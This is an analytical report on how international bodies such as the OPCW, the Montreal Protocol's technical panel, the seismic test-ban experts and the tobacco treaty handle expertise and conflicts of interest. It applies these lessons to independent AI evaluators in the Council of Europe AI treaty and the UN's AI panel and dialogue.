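Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. When they cannot settle a question on site, they send samples to designated laboratories, which have shown in tests that they can identify chemical weapons and related compounds. Any laboratory in a member state can seek this status, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, but governments nominate the laboratories that take the tests.

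OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the requirements for designation. A laboratory needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international quality standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. It must normally take one of OPCW's proficiency tests each calendar year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B.

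In a proficiency test, laboratories analyse samples to which the organisers have added chemicals without saying which. The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and used seven chemicals. OPCW (2026) published the grades of the 25 regular participants:

| Grade | What the laboratory identified, with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
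| C | More chemicals than it missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian army laboratory correctly named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not prove any of its answers.

Participants can also challenge the organisers. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. Participants discussed a preliminary report with OPCW staff and had two weeks to comment on their grades. A laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take the next test. By contrast, when the UN's Committee on NGOs keeps deferring an NGO's application, the NGO learns much less about what it would have to change.

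In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, four of them suspended. The published grades show that four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, fell short of the pass rule. The Japanese laboratory's last three grades were C, C and B, so it must get an A in each of its next two tests to meet the rule again. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples, whichever country it is in. Laboratories from China, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States all got As in the 58th test, so governments that distrust one another do submit their experts to the same test.

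The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and OPCW's Director-General chooses them, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. OPCW training material says that inspectors divide a sample into eight parts. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis. The state can therefore check the result against its own portion. OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case, which makes it harder for a government to pressure them.

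States still have 30 days to refuse any inspector OPCW proposes, and need not give a reason. This resembles the non-objection procedure in the cybersecurity talks but does less damage, because a refusal bars the inspector only from places under that state's control. Once OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that oversees OPCW's work. The annex gives states no similar right to refuse a laboratory.

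The laboratories' findings reach governments through the inspection report, which describes the methods used and includes any comments from the inspected state. If the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. The laboratories supply evidence on states' compliance but have no part in negotiating rules.

Most of the 29 OPCW-designated laboratories are military or defence laboratories, so the system is weak evidence of whether states would trust private evaluators with the same task. None is in Africa, although laboratories from Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania took the latest test. The OPCW pairs less experienced laboratories with established ones, and the two exchange staff for training. Without such help, a demanding test can limit the work to countries that already have the equipment.

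An examiner testing a chemist knows what is in the sample. Nobody has a complete list of what an advanced AI model can do, so an examiner could not grade an evaluator's report on a real model in the same way. The examiner could plant faults in a model and count how many each evaluator found and documented. That would expose incompetent evaluators, but passing would not prove that an evaluator could find a fault no one had thought to plant.

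### The Montreal Protocol's technical panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To set the pace, governments need to know whether refrigerators, fire extinguishers and farms can work without them. Many of the people with this knowledge work for companies that make or use the chemicals. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel includes such people and tries to control their conflicts of interest.

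According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel's rules date from 1989, and the parties adopted the current version in 2012. The rules provide for about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from developing countries. Governments nominate the members, and the Meeting of the Parties, where all the treaty's states are represented, appoints them for up to four years at a time. Below the panel are committees of about 20 specialists each. The committees' co-chairs appoint the specialists and can suggest candidates to governments, but they must consult the candidate's government. The panel also publishes a table of the expertise it has and lacks, so that governments can nominate people to fill the gaps.

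Members may not be current representatives of a government. They serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or NGOs, whoever nominated them. An engineer at a refrigerant manufacturer can therefore join a committee, but must declare that job, any shares in companies with an interest in the work and any relevant patents. Members renew these declarations every year and report important changes within 30 days. They must also say who pays for their work on the panel.

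Published declarations show the kinds of ties involved. Marta Pizano, co-chair of the committee on the pesticide methyl bromide, states that she is an independent consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the Protocol's projects. Roberto Peixoto, a co-chair of the refrigeration committee, describes himself as a part-time professor who also advises organisations on refrigeration and air conditioning. Someone with no such ties might be more independent but know less about the equipment.

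A member has a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity, appears to do so, or gives someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. The panel can exclude the member from decisions on the subject, or from the discussion as well, and still ask them factual questions. For example, a company's engineer could explain how a substitute chemical performs without voting on whether it is good enough.

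Members can withhold some information, for example to protect commercial secrets or national security, but they must say that they are doing so and stay out of all discussion of the affected topics. Such a rule would matter in AI, where many experts have signed confidentiality agreements with developers.

The conflict-of-interest rules are weakest on enforcement. If consultation fails, excluding a member from a subject takes the votes of three-quarters of the other members. On a panel of 20, that is 15 of 19, so five colleagues could keep a conflicted member in the discussion, and they may have worked with that member for years. An earlier decision by the parties called it essential to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and this voting rule is unlikely to meet that standard.

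The panel's meetings are closed to observers, and only members and people they designate see drafts. But anyone may submit information, and the panel can invite those who do to present it. This arrangement would count for little on Tallberg and colleagues' openness index, although it brings a great deal of outside knowledge into the treaty. The case supports their suggestion that bodies with technical tasks often get expertise without opening their meetings.

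Members agree on the reports by consensus, and negotiators receive them with any minority views included. The panel can comment on a committee's report but cannot rewrite it beyond agreed corrections. It presents technical and economic information and does not recommend policies. Governments can ignore the reports. They also have some influence over panel members, who need a new government nomination to serve another term.

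#### The methyl bromide exemptions

The arrangement came under strain over methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005 except for "critical uses" with no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments nominated the uses they wanted to keep, the methyl bromide committee assessed them, and the parties decided which to allow.

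The methyl bromide committee had to judge whether particular growers in particular countries needed an exemption, rather than just survey the alternatives and leave governments to draw their own conclusions. Growers stood to gain financially from an exemption, and the committee depended heavily on data from the governments and growers who wanted one. Whether an alternative is economically feasible depends on how much extra cost a grower should have to bear, which is partly a political question.

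The United States asked to use methyl bromide in 2005 at 39% of its 1991 consumption. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could not agree on exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they allowed the United States about 35%. Later that year they revised the procedures of their expert committee on methyl bromide, including its rules on disclosing interests. Expert advice gave other governments a basis for questioning the requests, but it did not settle the dispute. Methyl bromide use in developed countries fell steeply in the following years.

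An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty if it moved from describing what a model can do to deciding whether a company may release it. The ozone case may also be too favourable a guide. Many of the industry's experts had reason to help the treaty succeed, because chemical companies could profit by selling substitutes and companies that used the old chemicals wanted replacements that worked. AI developers may have no comparable reason to help governments find that a valuable model is unsafe.

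### Seismologists who tested a treaty before it existed

Unlike the Panel, which advises on an existing treaty, the Group of Scientific Experts worked for almost 20 years on how to monitor a nuclear test ban that governments had not yet begun to negotiate in earnest. The main difficulty was underground tests, which send waves through the earth as earthquakes do. Governments disagreed about whether anyone could reliably tell the two apart.

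The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group in July 1976, after Sweden proposed it. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists, but sometimes let scientists choose. Norway's foreign ministry asked NORSAR, a seismic research institute, to name the Norwegian experts, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna). The Group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) lists experts from 30 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and, as an observer, China. The report drew on more than 200 papers from national researchers, and the Group's members adopted it unanimously.

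By 1978 the Group had designed a monitoring system. More than 50 seismic stations around the world would use the weather services' existing network to report basic measurements of every signal they detected. International data centres would process the reports, and states could request detailed recordings of any event that worried them. The Group then tested the system, and *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) describes three large trials.

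| Trial | Participation | Experimental data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | The same three and Canberra |
| From 1995 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries | Washington |

The trials improved the design. After the second one, the Group settled on about 50 primary stations sending digital data continuously and about 100 auxiliary stations that would send data on request. It also replaced several data centres with one. Earthquakes supplied plenty of real signals, so the Group could test the system without anyone detonating a bomb.

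#### Politics inside the Group

Dahlman chaired the Group from 1983 and Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout, so both had reason to be proud of the work they describe. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a confidential report by a Canadian seismologist for his own government, gives a less polished account. It shows that governments limited what their scientists could do.

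The most important limit was on who would decide whether an event was an explosion. Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to want a powerful international centre that would analyse all the data. The Soviet expert made clear that his country would judge events for itself, and Basham was sure that the United States would insist on the same. A British expert proposed a centre that would do little more than locate events and pass on data. The governments that wanted to keep the decision prevailed, and under the final treaty member states, not the treaty's own staff, judge whether someone has broken it.

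States also controlled what the Group covered. After the United States objected, material on estimating an explosion's size was moved from the main report to an appendix. Dahlman says the Group covered only seismology "for political reasons", although monitoring under the treaty now also uses sensors that detect radioactive material and sound waves in the air and oceans.

In 1977 the Soviet Union had not supplied a list of its stations, which the other participants needed to work out how much the network could detect. Hoping to get some recordings out of the Soviet Union, an American expert suggested, half seriously, that everyone send samples to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station. The Soviet expert replied that this would be too much work for Basham. Patience seems to have worked better than pressure, since Moscow hosted one of the data centres in the first trial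 in 1984.

Money was another possible source of influence. The United States had paid for NORSAR's main set of instruments, chiefly to record Soviet tests, and cut its sensor clusters from 22 to 7 in 1976. It is unclear whether this affected what Norwegian scientists told the Group. Because the Group worked by consensus, the Soviet experts also had to agree to its reports, which gave some protection against bias towards either side.

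#### From trials to a treaty

The Group reported directly to the conference. In 1985 NORSAR also invited the whole conference to a workshop in Norway, where 84 people from 41 countries saw the equipment in use. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, the Group's members helped them, and the network it had outlined in 1978 became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. Ringdal and colleagues report that the system has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

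Dahlman attributes the Group's success partly to its official status, which made it easier for governments to pay for stations and trials, and partly to its continuity. The Group met for four weeks a year under a long mandate and had only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas many international bodies rotate the chair.

These reasons are plausible, but the Group cannot take credit for the political decision to negotiate. Its design was ready 18 years before the treaty, and talks began in earnest only after the Cold War ended. Its work also could not bring the treaty into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not.

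*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by VERTIC, a British non-profit that works on checking compliance with treaties, reports on two workshops about a similar group for nuclear disarmament. The 33 participants, half of them from governments, agreed that scientists could usefully start work before political conditions were favourable. However, VERTIC expected this group's task to be harder because inspectors would have to examine many kinds of material and equipment, some of it highly secret.

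AI is more like disarmament than seismology in that outside experts need permission to examine what they are assessing. Scientists in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without asking Moscow because seismic waves cross borders, but an evaluator cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer or a government allows it. The seismologists also had two decades to refine a method for detecting something that hardly changed, whereas an AI test can be out of date within months. Their use of trials is the easiest part of their approach to apply to AI. Institutes from rival countries could test the same model by an agreed method and compare results before any government committed to a treaty.

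### The tobacco treaty

All three bodies accepted experts with ties to governments or companies and tried to manage the consequences. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, by contrast treats contact with the tobacco industry as a danger in itself. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 describe the conflict between those interests and public health as irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to make any meetings public.

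The industry's record explains this severity. In 2000 an expert committee appointed by WHO examined internal documents that tobacco companies had released because of US lawsuits. It concluded that the companies had worked for years to undermine WHO, partly through scientists and organisations that did not disclose their ties to the industry. Disclosure rules like the ozone panel's would not have stopped people who were willing to hide who paid them.

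#### Observers and delegations

Outside organisations can observe conferences of the WHO's tobacco control treaty if they support its aims and have no links to the industry. Industry funding alone can be enough to exclude them. In 2012 and 2014 the parties declined to admit Interpol, the international police organisation, which had accepted a pledge of €15 million from Philip Morris International. They did so even though Interpol knew a good deal about cigarette smuggling, which they were trying to stop. An AI evaluator that took money from developers could be excluded in the same way, even if its tests were good.

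Under the guidelines, governments should also not put anyone who works for the industry, or to further its interests, on their delegations. Most other negotiations, including those on climate and cybersecurity, still allow this. In 2018 the parties asked both governments and observers to declare that the people they sent met this standard.

Governments still choose their own delegates, and some governments own tobacco companies. China's delegations have included officials from its state tobacco monopoly. The rules therefore bind outside organisations more tightly than states, which can present an industry's views as national policy. Because the parties usually decide by consensus, a few such states can also hold up a proposal.

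The parties held their eleventh and latest conference under these rules in Geneva in November 2025. Before it opened, the treaty's secretariat warned governments that the industry was trying to influence the outcome. The warning suggests that 17 years of guidelines had not ended the lobbying, though they had moved much of it outside the conference.

#### The knowledge that exclusion may cost

Critics object that the treaty also shuts out useful knowledge. Tobacco companies have studied e-cigarettes and heated tobacco in detail, and some public health researchers think these products could help smokers who would not otherwise quit. Groups representing users of these products have sought observer status without success. If delegates assume that anyone who favours the products speaks for the industry, they may dismiss good evidence, including evidence from scientists who reached that view independently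 but could not easily prove that they had.

The objection has some force, but the treaty offers other ways to get the information. Article 10 requires governments to make manufacturers disclose what their products contain and emit. WHO also coordinates a network of government, university and independent laboratories that test tobacco products. Officials can therefore demand facts from companies without giving them a say in policy. They do lose the chance to hear the companies' experts explain the results, and perhaps some early warning of mistakes in a draft.

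There is also evidence that industry expertise can make a technical standard worse. Tobacco companies were closely involved in the international standard for measuring tar and nicotine, which uses a machine to smoke cigarettes in a fixed way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes, which diluted the smoke and produced low readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply, and took in much more tar than the machine measured. The readings were accurate and repeatable, but they did not reflect what people inhaled. AI developers that help to write the tests for their own models could cause a similar problem without falsifying any results.

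### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to steer the body meant to control it. It can happen without bribery, since officials who rely on companies for information may gradually adopt the companies' view of what is practical, particularly if nobody else involved knows enough to disagree. Keeping independent experts out therefore makes capture more likely, and so does admitting experts who only appear independent.

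The ozone and tobacco treaties deal with this danger in opposite ways, and each approach makes sense given the industry involved. The ozone treaty aimed to change what companies made, and those with good substitutes stood to gain from it. The tobacco treaty aims to reduce sales of the industry's main product, so tobacco companies lose if it succeeds. The methyl bromide dispute suggests that this difference can also arise within one treaty. Industry knowledge was most useful when governments wanted to know which alternatives worked, and hardest to trust when they were deciding which users should get exemptions.

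AI does not match either case exactly. Developers might benefit from common safety rules that also bind their competitors, but each has a reason to want its own models to pass. It therefore makes sense to hear developers' views on how tests work but exclude them from judgements about their own products, much as the ozone panel can question a member it has excluded from a decision. An evaluator with financial ties to one developer could follow the same rule and still assess another developer's models, unless the two developers were close rivals.

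Copying the tobacco treaty in full would have greater drawbacks in AI than it does in public health. A laboratory can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them without the manufacturer's help. AI evaluators can test a released model in a similar way, but only the developer can give them access to an unreleased one or explain how it was trained. If officials and evaluators could have no dealings with developers, they would learn about the most advanced systems only after their release. A government could avoid this without relying on developers' goodwill by requiring them to give evaluators access, as Article 10 requires tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients.

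## The record of AI negotiations so far

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The treaty's negotiators let outside groups attend the main meetings but drafted the text without them. The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. Outsiders can join both more easily, but neither produces binding rules.

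### The Council of Europe treaty

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. It draws on interviews with seven people, including government and European Commission officials, a civil society representative and a business representative, so it does not depend on one side's memory. Much of the other evidence comes from groups that governments shut out of the drafting.

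From 2019 to 2021 a preparatory committee studied whether a treaty was needed. Only member states could make decisions, but observers could speak, submit papers and join working groups. Three members of an excluded group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, recall in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that civil society attended every meeting for two years and worked with national delegations and the secretariat.

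A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, companies could attend if they had a partnership agreement with the organisation, while civil society and research bodies needed the committee's approval to attend as observers. Hoxtell reports that this approval required every member state's agreement, which probably kept numbers down. In all, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part.

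#### How the drafting closed

In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group that only governments could attend. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a civil liberties organisation, cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had asked for the change to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally decided the matter, and that the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision because the Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign the convention.

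The story about the minutes rests on those sources, but Hoxtell's interviews support the claim that Britain and the United States pushed for closed drafting. Some EU states agreed. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first favoured letting civil society in but gave way. The United States was itself an observer with no vote, but it had influence because its signature was valuable, and civil society observers had nothing comparable to offer.

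Civil society observers attended the committee's plenary meetings and could comment on drafts, and the committee published versions of the text in February and July 2023. Statewatch's claim that civil society had been excluded from "the process" therefore goes too far. But the drafting group's papers were classified, so observers could not show them to their own members for advice. They also had little time to respond. Some groups repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

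#### What civil society wanted and what it got

The two biggest disputes were over private companies and national security. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) contains the main demands that excluded groups sent to the committee's chair that July. The table compares civil society's demands with Hoxtell's account of the final text.

| Issue | Civil society's demand | Treaty adopted in May 2024 |
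|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Cover them by default | Covers public authorities and companies acting for them; each state decides whether and how to apply the obligations to other companies, and must declare its choice when it ratifies |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Exempt, on the understanding that such activities respect international law, including human rights law |
| Impact assessments | Mandatory and open to the public | Mandatory |
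| Unacceptable uses of AI | Clear criteria for prohibiting them | Leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities |

Civil society lost on the two main issues but had some success elsewhere. Hoxtell credits it with helping to secure the impact assessments, the reference to human rights law in the national security exemption, and language on environmental assessments in the treaty's explanatory report. A government negotiator said that civil society's arguments had changed the wording. Governments that have just closed a meeting have reason to credit civil society with influence, but the civil society interviewee also described some of these points as successes.

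#### The case for closed drafting

Negotiators may find it easier to make concessions in private. A government that makes a concession in public can look weak at home, and opponents can organise against the concession before the government has won anything in return. In a closed meeting, a delegate can suggest a compromise, see how others react and withdraw it. Officials told Hoxtell that a group of only states would work faster and speak more frankly, particularly since countries' positions had been leaking.

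The United States had further reasons to want the negotiations kept private. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the American delegation could not promise rules for companies when Congress might never pass them. The delegation also wanted to avoid publicly demanding that a human rights treaty exempt companies.

Both sides made concessions. The Commission accepted that states could choose how to deal with companies, and the United States accepted an exemption for national security that it had opposed. It is harder to show that negotiating in private made either concession possible. The Commission's concession made little difference to the EU, because its own AI Act would bind companies in its member states anyway. The United States accepted the exemption after concluding that the EU and others could not change their position.

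The secrecy was also incomplete. In June 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States was trying to weaken the treaty, and governments still reached agreement nine months later. Privacy may have helped them settle the details, but they did not need to keep their main positions secret to get a deal.

#### Whether closure changed the outcome

Most of the limits that civil society disliked predate the closure. Governments and observers had by September 2022 commented on the first draft, which Statewatch published. That draft already covered only AI systems that the public sector operated. American negotiators had made clear from the start that they could not accept binding rules for other companies, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. The Commission had no mandate to include national security uses in the treaty. Its position followed an argument among EU governments over the AI Act,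 which observers in Strasbourg could not have settled.

The drafting group also excluded businesses, but they still largely got what they wanted, which was general principles, a narrow definition of AI and no new direct obligations. Many stopped attending plenaries after the July 2023 draft showed that they had little to worry about. Agreeing with powerful governments seems to have mattered more than having a seat in the drafting group.

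An open meeting might have made the most difference on national security, because the United States and civil society both wanted the treaty to cover it. American officials wanted to prevent governments with poor human rights records from joining without accepting limits on their use of AI for national security. In an open drafting group, European delegates would have had to defend the exemption in front of European human rights organisations. They might have agreed to narrower wording, although the Commission could not have abandoned the exemption without new instructions.

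A Verfassungsblog post compares two Council of Europe conventions. The Council updated its data protection convention with civil society taking part, but drafted its 2001 cybercrime convention in private. Because the first protects individuals' rights and the second helps police forces work together, differences between the two texts may have nothing to do with who was present.

On this evidence, closed drafting probably did not decide the main disputes. It may have kept observers from winning improvements in wording, but only the drafting group's records could show this. The benefit of accommodating the United States has also shrunk. It signed in September 2024, but by November 2025 Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

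#### How technical expertise reached the committee

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had a larger role than an ordinary observer. It published a guide to the treaty's main ideas in 2021, then worked with the Council of Europe on HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee discussed a draft in plenary, with civil society present, and published the method in November 2024. In June 2025 about 100 people from 30 countries trained in its use.

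This kind of work might suit an evaluator better than arguing over treaty wording. HUDERIA gives officials questions to ask about a system and a way to record and reduce its risks, so people who test systems have something specific to contribute. But the institute needed the organisation to choose it as a partner, and governments do not have to use the method.

Outsiders may get another chance to influence how the treaty works. Once it is in force, its parties will meet regularly to review it, under rules of procedure they write themselves. Hoxtell expects EU members to be the largest group among the first to ratify. If so, these governments, whose negotiator once favoured open drafting, could have the most say over who attends the meetings.

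### The UN's Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. That limit removes one of the subjects on which governments are most reluctant to admit outsiders, but it also excludes some of the most dangerous uses.

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General recommends candidates from an open call, looking for expertise in AI and related fields and a balance of regions and sexes. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but people can also apply without a government's support. Every member of the ozone treaty's technical panel, by contrast, needs a government nomination.

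The resolution's rules on conflicts of interest cover much less than the ozone panel's. Members must keep the disclosures they made as candidates up to date, but the resolution does not define a disqualifying conflict, appoint anyone to judge one or require a member to withdraw from a discussion. An evaluator whose employer earns fees from an AI developer could therefore join the Panel after disclosing those fees. Unless the Panel adopted stricter rules of its own, the evaluator could then help write about that developer's systems.

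In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint all 40 of the Secretary-General's candidates to the Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the Panel an overreach by the UN. Under the rules of the UN cybersecurity talks, one objection was enough to keep out an organisation, but here the United States, the world's leading AI power, could not stop the Panel. The vote did not oblige the United States to consider the Panel's findings, however.

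The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A few days later, a co-chair of the Dialogue summed up the Panel's warning that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify them and that many countries could not test or audit AI systems. His remarks are taken from an automatically generated United Nations transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

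Independent evaluators could help with that problem, but the Panel cannot commission them to test a model, because its job is to analyse existing research. It may consult outside experts informally and set up working groups. Evaluators can probably reach the Panel most reliably by publishing good research that it can use.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue's annual session lasts up to two days. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López, who also chairs the UN cybersecurity talks, led the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

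#### Who could register, speak and co-chair

NGOs, universities and companies all applied through a United Nations website, submitting a copy of each participant's passport and a signed nomination letter. The instructions did not ask for consultative status, so for-profit evaluators, which are ineligible for it, could still apply. The instructions described no procedure for states to object. The organisers reviewed every registration, which gave UN staff some discretion.

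Outsiders could speak as well as watch. In each of the four thematic discussions, invited speakers went first, followed by governments and other participants who had signed up in advance, according to UN Transcripts. A government and an outside organisation co-chaired each discussion. Both could apply to the United Nations for these roles until 28 May. Governments had to put forward a minister or someone of similar rank, and organisations a senior representative.

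This was generous by the standards of most UN meetings. An organisation could help run a discussion alongside a minister, whereas accredited organisations in the cybersecurity talks got four minutes each. But the speakers' list was too long for the time available, and the session overran. López hoped in her closing remarks for "more time" to hear all the speakers.

#### How many people attended

Published attendance figures differ widely. The United Nations gives one set in its official FAQ, and Tammsaar gave another in his closing speech. Two more appear in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an article by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a report on meetings held the next day.

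| Source | Participants | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, official answers | Over 3,000 | 163 | Over 1,000 |
| Tammsaar's closing speech | Over 4,200 registered | Nearly 170 | 1,800 |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 | Not given |
| Global Network Initiative | About 2,200 | Over 100 | Not given |

Tammsaar counted people who had registered, some of whom probably never came. The EU seems to have repeated his total without saying that it counted registrations. The lowest figure comes from an account of a discussion with both co-chairs the day after the session, so it may be an early estimate. Even that figure would make the Dialogue far larger than the Council of Europe negotiations.

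#### Two accounts of the session

The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of converging views, listed on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. First, AI has great promise if governments weigh it against the risks. Second, countries have unequal access to computing power, data and skills, and need investment and help to catch up. Third, governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate. These are the co-chairs' own observations, which no government had to approve.

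Civil society's account is more critical. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote together, praises the co-chairs and describes the session as an important start. But it says that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that some discussions neglected human rights and that outsiders had few chances to talk directly with governments. It calls for more speaking places for civil society and help with visas. It also calls on the organisers to confirm speakers properly and to stop changing panels less than two weeks beforehand.

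The coalitions also wanted the summary to include a precautionary approach to AI, bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, and attention to AI's environmental harms. None of these is among the four areas of convergence, which do include human rights, but in general terms that commit nobody to a particular measure. Human rights groups had a similar experience in the Universal Periodic Review, where McMahon found that states' recommendations often matched civil society's only loosely.

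Safety is a more striking omission. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked help with capacity building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building became one of the four areas of convergence, but safety did not, even though it had its own thematic discussion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* does not list safety among the summary's recurring themes either. The co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety, but the result looks closer to the governments' priorities than to those of the outsiders who sent in most of the submissions.

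### Whether wide attendance matters without a treaty to negotiate

States have less to lose by admitting outsiders when nobody is drafting a text. The United Nations presents the lack of negotiation as an advantage, because it lets every country take part on an equal footing. The absence of negotiation also means an organisation can attend, speak and even co-chair a discussion without affecting what any government must do.

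Tallberg and colleagues found that bodies with more democratic members tended to be more open, but these two processes show the opposite pattern. The democracies that led the Council of Europe talks closed the drafting, while a UN forum that includes every kind of government welcomed more than a thousand organisations. The tasks of the two bodies seem to explain this better than their membership does. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the finding that states let outsiders do less in bodies that make decisions.

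In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue that the Dialogue can do little for less powerful groups because the UN cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They say that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms and now need governments to act. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's meetings complained that nobody could tell how their contributions affected the results. Only 19 of the 180 people at those meetings represented governments.

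These are good reasons not to treat attendance as influence, but the Dialogue could still matter indirectly. Aneja and Gupta also note that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries' governments to influence global AI governance. Officials from a country with no AI testing institute could meet people who test models for a living. If Rietig's findings on climate apply here, advice at this early stage may do more good than a speech during final negotiations.

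The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is also more likely to affect what governments agree. Resolution 79/325 asks the session's co-chairs to hold consultations between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The co-chairs must take outside contributions into account, but the resolution gives outsiders no right to attend the consultations. If governments start arguing over wording in them, the UN may end up with open plenaries and closed drafting, as the Council of Europe did.

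During the same review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and Dialogue continue and on what terms, so an evaluator that gained easy access in 2026 has no lasting right to it.

### Invitations to company executives

AI companies have also reached political leaders without accreditation. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in Évian. The following month a new commission under the UN's telecommunications agency held its first meeting. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

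Tanner and colleagues list many of the people and companies involved in these meetings, but no independent evaluators. Leaders may reasonably want to question the people who build the most advanced systems. But if no one present has tested the companies' safety claims, leaders are exposed to the kind of influence that the ozone panel's rules try to control.

### The US–China talks and the Chinese-led organisation

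Much less is known about outside access to talks between the two leading AI powers. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel to handle AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details. It is unclear whether any outside organisation has taken part or advised either side.

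Talks between two governments do not need accreditation rules, since each government decides whom to bring and consult. In the US-China talks, an evaluator would have to persuade one government to use its work, and the other might then distrust it. The two governments also publish so few details that outsiders who are not consulted have little to comment on.

China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and may be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Participants in the discussion they summarise saw the organisation as more symbolic than substantive. It is not yet clear how it will treat outside groups.

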